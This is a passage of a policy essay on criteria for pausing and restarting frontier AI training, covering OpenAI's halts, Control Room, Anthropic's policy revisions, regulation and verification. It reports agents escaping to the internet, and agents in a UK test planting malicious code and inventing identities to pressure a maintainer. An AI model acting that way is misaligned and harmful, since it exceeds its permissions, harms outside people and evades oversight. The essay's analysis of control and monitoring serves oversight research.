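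On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, an agent in a training run reached the public internet. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful contact, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued for roughly two and a half hours after the alert, until staff shut it down manually.

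OpenAI responded with a wider halt than the one in August, covering all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. According to 日本時事新聞, this lasted until 1 October, and OpenAI added barriers at two independent layers. It also decided never to resume training the model involved. (Its decision that month to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra concerned a release.)

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the upgrades OpenAI had made after the July break-in were insufficient. The failure shows the weakness of a resume condition that a company can meet just by installing controls. One failure doesn't prove that restarting in August was a mistake, because any restart carries some risk.

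A better condition would require a demonstration. For example, OpenAI could have required that a team of attackers using its strongest models try for two weeks to reach the internet and fail, and that the automatic stop work in ten out of ten unannounced drills. A drill might well have exposed the fault in the automatic stop before an agent did.

### Four rules for stopping a run

Between August and November, OpenAI published several rules for stopping work in progress. They differ most in what happens when no one is available.

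| Rule | Trigger | Who or what can stop the work | If nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30-minute limit (August) | A likely breach of a critical security boundary that staff cannot show to be a false alarm within 30 minutes | The safety, security and research teams | Work continues |
| Unanswered alerts (September) | A priority alert that nobody acknowledges in time | An automatic pause | Work stops |
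| Safety case (September) | A missing case, a veto, or a new problem that undermines the case | Any one of the senior reviewers | Work cannot start or continue |
| Control Room (November) | An instruction to stop, or a failure of Control Room itself | Staff or monitoring software | Work continues, unless Control Room has failed |

The 30-minute limit sensibly puts the burden of proof on staff who want to continue, because they have to show "conclusively" that the alarm is false.

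This will cause some needless pauses. For example, if 19 of the 20 such alerts raised in a month are false and staff can clear four-fifths of those 19 in time, the remaining four or so will each stop a run. That seems tolerable if a run can restart the same day.

The weak point is that OpenAI only "expected" its teams to pause. If the alert on 20 September had the highest priority, the time limit expired two hours before staff ended the run. A rule that depends on tired people quickly making an unwelcome decision needs a default that takes effect if they don't act.

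Under the September guidelines, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. This rule alone would not have stopped the 20 September run, because somebody acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The two rules would work better as a single timer that only a documented finding of a false alarm can switch off.

### The veto and the written dissent

Most of the September guidelines concern the decision to start or continue a training run. OpenAI presented them as initial and expected them to change. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure, which OpenAI was still putting into practice.

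The team that wants to train a model writes the safety case. Another team member then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and assessing the risk independently, and the training team has to reply. The case goes to senior leaders, each of whom can veto the run. They include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

Giving each reviewer a veto catches more bad cases than a majority vote, but it also blocks more good ones. Suppose three reviewers, acting independently, each have a 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw and a 10% chance of objecting to a sound case. With individual vetoes, they would block 87.5% of fatally flawed cases and 27% of sound ones. With majority voting, they would block 50% of the flawed cases and about 3% of the sound ones. For a training run that could do serious harm, the extra false alarms are probably worth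 it.

But the reviewers are unlikely to be independent, because they read the same document and answer to the same chief executive. In the extreme case, where all three notice or miss the same flaws, they catch half of them, the same as a single reviewer would. The written dissent may help more than the number of vetoes, because it gives the reviewers something to read that the training team didn't write. Its value depends on who writes it, since a junior colleague who hopes to join the next big run is poorly placed to argue for stopping this one.

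OpenAI's guidelines let one official stop a training run that everybody else wants, and no run goes ahead without an accepted case. As written, this is a much stronger default than Nunn–McCurdy's, which lets one official continue a program that the law would otherwise end. But the officials who hold OpenAI's veto are executives of the company that wants the model, so they lack the independence of a clinical trial's monitoring committee.

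The guidelines also make a senior leader directly responsible for each run's safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews. This gives leaders a reason to take alerts seriously if reviews reward handling them well. But if reviews simply count incidents, leaders will want fewer events to qualify as incidents, much like the bank officers who avoided classifying loans as risky.

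Perhaps the most useful provision applies after approval. It calls for the company to have a plan ready for immediately pausing every affected run if somebody discovers a new problem, such as a security flaw, that could invalidate the safety case. This ties the halt to the assumptions behind the case, or K in Zave and Jackson's formula. A team can stop as soon as it learns that one of its reasons for thinking the run was safe no longer holds, without waiting for a model to exploit the flaw.

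### What 35 seconds measures

In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping models in its research. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026), the system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and monitoring software can use it to pause a job without waiting for a person. If Control Room breaks down, or someone disables or tampers with it, models cannot continue until it works again.

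The 35 seconds start at the decision to stop, whether a person makes it or it is automatic. On 20 September, most of the time passed before that decision or while staff carried out the stop by hand. If a similar alert came 12 minutes after the first sign of trouble, staff used their full 30 minutes to investigate, and Control Room took its full 35 seconds, the model would remain active for almost 43 minutes after the first sign of trouble. The 35 seconds that OpenAI advertised would be a little over 1% of that time.

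Minutes are also a crude measure when many agents work at once. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem. In 43 minutes, a group of that size would do about 7,000 hours of work, more than three years' work for one full-time worker. A stop criterion for large groups of agents should perhaps limit how much they can do while staff are deciding. For example, OpenAI could freeze all of a group's outside connections as soon as the alert goes off, and use the 30 minutes to decide whether to restore them.

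When Control Room fails, the company's most valuable research stops, which is the clearest case of a safe default in any of these rules. Nobody has to notice the failure, judge how serious it is or overrule a colleague. The prospect of a stoppage also gives the company a strong commercial reason to keep the system working.

These triggers work only where activity is monitored. OpenAI told reporters in August that it had previously monitored only its "highest risk workloads" closely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It has since extended its monitoring to nearly all uses of its frontier models, inside and outside the company.

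### What the halt and the rules cost

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures for either. It estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, though this varies widely between workloads.

A company that uses 1,000 chips to run its agents therefore needs about 200 more to monitor them. If its number of chips is fixed, monitoring takes a sixth of the total. Over a year, that is as much computing as the company would lose by switching off the same agents for two months. By this rough measure, maintaining the ability to stop takes about four times as much computing each year as the two-week pause.

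The cost of monitoring affects how long the rules will last. A halt is a visible, temporary sacrifice, while monitoring costs money every day, even when nothing happens. A developer under pressure could save money by monitoring only a sample of its runs. The 30-minute limit would formally remain in force but apply to fewer runs. A stop criterion should therefore specify what share of the work the monitors must cover.

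### The UK institute's pause

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests companies' models for the British government, also had to halt work that summer. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that agents under test had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) reported that the agents had tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and had invented online identities to pressure its maintainer.

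The agents came from both OpenAI and Anthropic. This counts against the claim that Anthropic's guardrails make a pause unnecessary, but doesn't refute it, because AISI had switched off some safety filters and given the agents open internet access. AISI does this to find out what models can do in the worst case.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, named three changes it had to make before resuming them, and reported on those changes in October. As in OpenAI's July halt, the trigger was the incident itself. The resume condition was better because a short public list, written during the pause, lets outsiders ask about each item separately and makes it harder for the institute to decide later that two of the three are enough. OpenAI's August account of the 30-minute limit, by comparison, covers when staff should pause a run but not what they must show before restarting it.

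A list of changes still has the weakness that OpenAI's restart exposed, because an organization can complete every item without proving that they work together. Like OpenAI, AISI also judged its own progress.

AISI had less reason to hurry, because it has no model to sell. But when an independent tester pauses, developers can still release models on schedule, with less known about them, whereas a pause in training delays a possibly dangerous model. AISI paused in the summer when OpenAI was preparing to release its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A tester's stop criterion should therefore name somebody who can take over the most urgent tests, or the developer should have to wait for those tests.

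## Who can change, waive or enforce the criteria

OpenAI and AISI both judged for themselves whether they had done enough to restart. A company that writes its own criteria can also rewrite them, and nobody in the United States can yet make it keep a criterion it wants to drop. Anthropic, which published the first frontier safety framework, has often rewritten its criteria and has documented each change.

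### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and was on its ninth version by July 2026. The early versions paired each capability threshold with a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), that Anthropic had to put in place before proceeding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

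Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal was to make developers build safeguards urgently, because they could not train the next model without them. This worked at least once, when Anthropic built filters that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons to meet the ASL-3 standard, and deployed them in May 2025.

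Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It now keeps two lists. The first covers what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, such as maintaining the ASL-3 protections. The second covers what it thinks the whole industry should do, including security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic says it can't commit to the second list unilaterally.

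Two new documents partly replace the old commitment. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals that Anthropic will grade itself on. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall risk from Anthropic's models and explains why the company decided to proceed. Anthropic would have needed a waiver under the old policy to train a model without the required safeguards, but it can now do so and describe the gap in a report.

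In April 2026, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Any company has this freedom, and outsiders can't predict from the statement when Anthropic would pause.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. The officer also approves decisions about models and settles how to interpret the policy. Anthropic publishes each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no chance to object beforehand.

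### Did the rules change when they began to bind?

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem. If it stopped while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It conceded that this had not happened yet.

In the post that announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Tests rarely showed clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial on biological risk, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such trials finish. Some safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

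Critics reply that a criterion is easy to keep until it gets in the way, and that developers relax it when it does. The record that Anthropic (2026) keeps of its own changes gives them some support:

| Date | What was happening | What Anthropic changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | It had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit. | It extended the limit to six months. |
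| May 2025 | It was days away from applying ASL-3 for the first time. | It excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security has to stop. |
| February 2026 | It was finding it harder to rule out that its models could replace an entry-level researcher. | It removed that threshold, along with the duty to argue in writing that it had dealt with the resulting risks. |

Anthropic has a plausible explanation for each change. For example, rushed tests had been worse, and few employees are in a position to steal a model. The timing doesn't prove bad faith, because people usually discover what is wrong with a rule when they first have to apply it. Some changes made the policy stricter. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs, and in April 2026 it let the trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report.

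Anthropic could make it easier to tell whether a model passed because it was safer or because the rule had changed. It could apply each new version of its criteria only to models whose training starts after publication, so that nobody could change a rule between a test and the decision that depends on it. It could also report each model's results against both the old and new thresholds, as a weapons program should do with its baselines.

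Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI but speaking only for themselves, assess the rewrite in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They disliked it at first, mainly because dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more favorable after a closer look, because they had doubted that Anthropic would really pause and the old policy had always contained an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency". The 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

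They also argue that the old commitment gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause. The loan officers had the same problem. Removing the penalty should make the reports more honest, but an honest report would then have fewer consequences. Williams and Freund would rather Anthropic be candid about what it will do than make a promise it would break. They still object that Anthropic chooses its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

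### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than that developer's.

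The public announcement is the most useful of these conditions because outsiders can check it. The condition on overall risk is weaker than it looks because a reckless competitor makes it easier to meet. The more dangerous the rival's system is, the less OpenAI's own system will seem to add to the overall risk. OpenAI also decides whether the rival's safeguards are comparable.

Anthropic now starts from a modest standard and promises to raise it in certain cases, whereas OpenAI may lower the demanding standard it starts from. Anthropic's promises are in Appendix A of its policy, where "highly capable" refers to a model that meets its threshold for automated research.

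| If Anthropic has | Then it will |
| --- | --- |
| A highly capable model, or one coming soon, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' protection, and delay until it does |
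| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

These clauses don't cover what may be the most likely case, in which several companies reach the threshold at about the same time and at least one of them is careless. Nothing in the appendix would require Anthropic to delay in that case, even though the danger might be greatest then. Anthropic says that being the only company to stop wouldn't help much, but that it would strongly consider a pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

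Even the covered cases depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors, and it admits it will often lack the information to tell whether a case applies. The second clause is the hardest to trigger because it requires strong evidence about all competitors, and one secretive competitor is enough to prevent Anthropic from having it.

### A race between two developers

Two imaginary developers, Alpha and Beta, illustrate the collective action problem. Each can hold its next model back until the safeguards are ready, or race ahead. The scores show how good each outcome is for each company, counting both profit and the chance of a disaster. Alpha's score comes first.

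| | Beta holds | Beta races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpha holds | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Alpha races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Alpha does better by racing whether Beta holds (5 instead of 4) or races (2 instead of 0). Beta is in the same position, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both held. A private promise by Alpha to hold doesn't help, because Beta's best reply is still to race.

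Suppose a law requires both companies to hold and fines a racer 5 points. The effect depends on how likely the racer is to get caught. At a 30% chance of detection, the expected fine is 1.5. Racing against a company that holds is then worth 3.5, less than the 4 from holding, so neither has a reason to cheat first. But racing against a racer is worth 0.5, still more than the 0 from holding, so each will hold only if it trusts the other to hold. If better verification raises the chance of detection to 50%, the expected fine is 2.5, and holding is better whatever the other company does.

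Verification can help even without a fine. Suppose each company commits to hold for as long as inspectors confirm that the other is holding, and the scores build up evenly over a year. If Beta secretly races and the inspectors find out after *m* months, Alpha starts racing too, and Beta's score for the year is:

(5m + 2(12 − m)) / 12

This is below 4 as long as *m* is less than 8, so the inspectors have eight months to catch Beta before cheating becomes worthwhile. In reality they would probably have less time, because a company whose models help build better models could keep its lead after its rival started racing.

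All this assumes that a company gets nothing if it holds alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top" in which recruits choose the more responsible company and tell the others why, so the others copy it. Suppose this raises the score for holding alone from 0 to 3. Alpha would then hold even if Beta raced. But with Alpha holding, Beta would still score more by racing than by holding (5 against 4), so a good example alone wouldn't stop it.

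The evidence from 2026 on whether pausing hurts a company commercially is mixed. OpenAI wrote that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it still released a leading model in November. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November to at least January. Its share price rose by about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Investors may have been reacting to something else, but they evidently didn't regard the delay as a catastrophe. Companies near the front of the field seem able to pause briefly without serious commercial harm, though none has tried a long pause.

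### What the law binds

A few governments have begun to require written criteria, though most leave the developer to choose them.

| Instrument | What a developer has to do | Penalty or power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, justify material changes within 30 days, and report serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with incidents reported within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
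| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model in the EU. |
| EU Code of Practice | Nothing, unless the developer signs, but following it is a way to show compliance with the Act | Through the Act |
| White House accord | Keep voluntary commitments | None |

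SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable, at least while they remain in its framework, which is an improvement over promises made only in a blog post. It also gives cautious companies a reason to keep their promises as vague as the "overall judgment" that xAI now relies on. A company can also rewrite a criterion it dislikes, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate compliance documents for these laws. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and puts what the statutes require in a Frontier Compliance Framework. So the document that gets the most public attention may not be the one a court would enforce.

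New York's legislature went further in the bill it passed in 2025, which would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after agreeing on amendments that replaced this prohibition with duties closer to California's. The original wording would have given the state a release criterion, but two honest judges might have applied it differently.

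The EU could fine a company with $50 billion in annual sales up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the $1 million maximum for one violation of California's SB 53. In the game between Alpha and Beta, a fine works only if it outweighs the gain from racing, and $1 million would not change the decision of any company at the frontier. SB 53 probably influences companies more through embarrassment than through the fine.

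Neither state law lets an official stop a training run or a release. The Commission can withdraw a model only from the European market, so it can't prevent a company from training that model in Texas and using it there.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is broader but not binding. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

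These dates are at least testable, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has an auditor. But the auditors are due a month before the standards, so at first they will have no common rules to audit against. The companies also choose and pay the auditors. The accord's standards could adopt a sensible rule from Anthropic's own policy, which says that an outside reviewer of a Risk Report may not have a financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income.

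### Perplexity as a shared threshold

OpenAI has proposed a measure that every developer could use. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist argued for perplexity as a way to compare developers and inform shared safety standards (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage it has never seen and records the probability *p* that it assigned to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. For *N* tokens, the log-perplexity is:

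L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower number means better prediction. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, e⁻ᴸ gives the typical probability the model assigned to the correct token. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the company's figures:

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
| --- | --- | --- |
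| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

This would make an unusually good tripwire in some respects. It is a single number that takes few resources to measure, and a developer knows it during pretraining, before the model has learned to act. It would also reflect improvements that a limit on computing power would miss, since developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of chips.

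Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the figures but points to two problems, one of which is that developers split text into tokens differently, so their scores aren't comparable. If one model divides a page into 250 tokens and averages 0.8 per token, and another divides it into 200 and averages 1.0, both total 200 and so predict the page equally well. But a rule to stop any model that averages below 0.9 would stop only the first. A shared rule could fix this by dividing each model's total by the number of characters.

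The other problem, which is harder to fix, is that perplexity mostly measures pretraining, while much of a model's ability comes from the reinforcement learning that follows. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, despite almost three years of progress between them. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed both. If regulators adopted a limit, a developer could also stop pretraining just short of it and use the rest of its compute for reinforcement learning.

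On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, based a policy proposal on the measure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI did not say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

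Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is fair to the proposal as it stands, but it seems too harsh in principle, since a limit that moves can still stop a company if somebody else decides when to move it. OpenAI has the parts of a usable criterion but hasn't put them together. It could say, for example, that no developer may train below 0.70 on a text held by an outside body until its monitors have caught at least 190 of 200 violations that independent testers planted in its current models' work. Perplexity would then only determine when the test is due, which suits a measure that is easy to compute but crude.

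### A waiting period and a power to block

Amodei published a rival plan on the same day. It would require a risk assessment each time a company begins to train a frontier model or deploys one internally. It would also require testing by government agencies or organizations they license. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable (Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Amodei wants these decisions to follow a well-defined administrative process so that they aren't arbitrary or secret.

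Of the current proposals, only Amodei's would let someone outside the company halt a training run. But the trigger is "unacceptable", which his outline doesn't define. An official would have the same difficulty applying that word as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has with "sufficiently minimize", although a company could challenge the official's decision in public.

Amodei also proposes a "speed limit" that would require a company to wait after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the next one. Parekh puts the proposed legal wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait for models that advance the frontier. That wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

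The wait slows research by less than its length, because researchers can go on using the previous model. How much less depends on how much better the new model is:

| New model's effect on the speed of research | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 15 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 81 days |

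For example, a company that works with the old model for 90 days achieves what it could have done in 45 with a model twice as fast, so it loses 45 days. Even if nobody measures the acceleration, the rule delays the company little while progress is ordinary and much more when each model greatly accelerates the next, which is when a pause is most valuable.

A 14-day wait is also easy to check, but it is harder to decide when one must start. A company could release ten small improvements, none "significantly greater" than the last, and never have to wait. A cumulative rule would prevent this, for example by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait. The wait also needs a condition for resuming, such as a finished set of tests with no unexplained failure, because the 14 days will end regardless of what anyone finds.

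Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining until January has the same gap. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve its security and the quality of the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay was voluntary and had no published trigger, and Anthropic hasn't published what it must achieve before pretraining starts.

### Verifying that everyone has stopped

Both plans need someone with access to a company's internal work. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed embedded evaluators. These outsiders would have roughly the same access as an employee, and would check that the company follows its safety commitments and report incidents. They would examine how a model is trained as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic committed to the idea immediately and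 has begun to work with such evaluators.

Evaluators embedded in a company would have a much better chance than outside testers of noticing a secret training run or an unreported pause in monitoring. But they can grow too close to the company, a familiar complaint about bank supervisors. And if they are there at the company's invitation, the company can remove them when they become inconvenient. A law could settle this by giving them a right to stay and a duty to report to someone outside the company.

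| Proposal | Trigger | Who verifies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's shared thresholds | Successive levels of capability, perhaps in perplexity | Not specified |
| Amodei's blocking power | An unacceptable risk to the public | Government agencies or licensed testers |
| Amodei's legal wait | A model with significantly greater capabilities | Not specified, but embedded evaluators could do it |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A model that advances the frontier | Anthropic |

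A halt across several countries would need evidence that outsiders can collect without being invited. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes one possible tool, in which AI chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the owner for training records that account for each saved copy.

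The sample of chips could be fairly small. If a forbidden run uses 1% of a company's chips, 299 randomly chosen chips have a 95% chance of including at least one from that run, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. But the inspectors have to know where all the chips are, since a run on undeclared chips would never enter the sample. Reinforcement learning also makes inspection harder, because the model spends much of that stage attempting tasks, which puts a workload on the chips much like that of serving customers.

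Competition law generally forbids rivals to coordinate how much they produce, so companies in one country can't simply agree to slow down. Amodei acknowledges that some useful coordination would need government support. He proposes both talks with China and stricter controls on chip exports, with the controls meant to let American companies slow down without losing their lead. These aims conflict somewhat, because a government that expects to fall further behind has less reason to let inspectors count its chips.

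### Who gains from the rules

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules in its favor. In September, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial pressure can make the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Anthropic therefore had an interest in a slowdown that applied to everyone.

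Amodei has replied that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because one company that defects can endanger the public. This explains why a rule has to cover every company, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's version is the right one.

Mandatory testing could entrench large companies. If testing cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual sales would spend 0.04% of its sales on it, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers from unnecessary burdens, which would help if the law defined "smaller" by the danger of a company's models as well as its size. The waiting period, by contrast, mainly delays the leader and gives the others time to catch up, because it applies to models that advance the frontier.

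Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed. A company that wanted only to protect itself would more likely ask Congress to override stricter state laws.

The risk of regulatory capture is probably highest when the numerical limits are set. OpenAI knows better than anyone how its next model will score on perplexity, and Anthropic knows how long a delay its schedule can absorb, so each could recommend a limit that suits it. Choosing a sensible threshold requires the companies' data, but lawmakers could leave the choice to people with no financial stake in any AI developer and require them to publish their reasons whenever they change the threshold.
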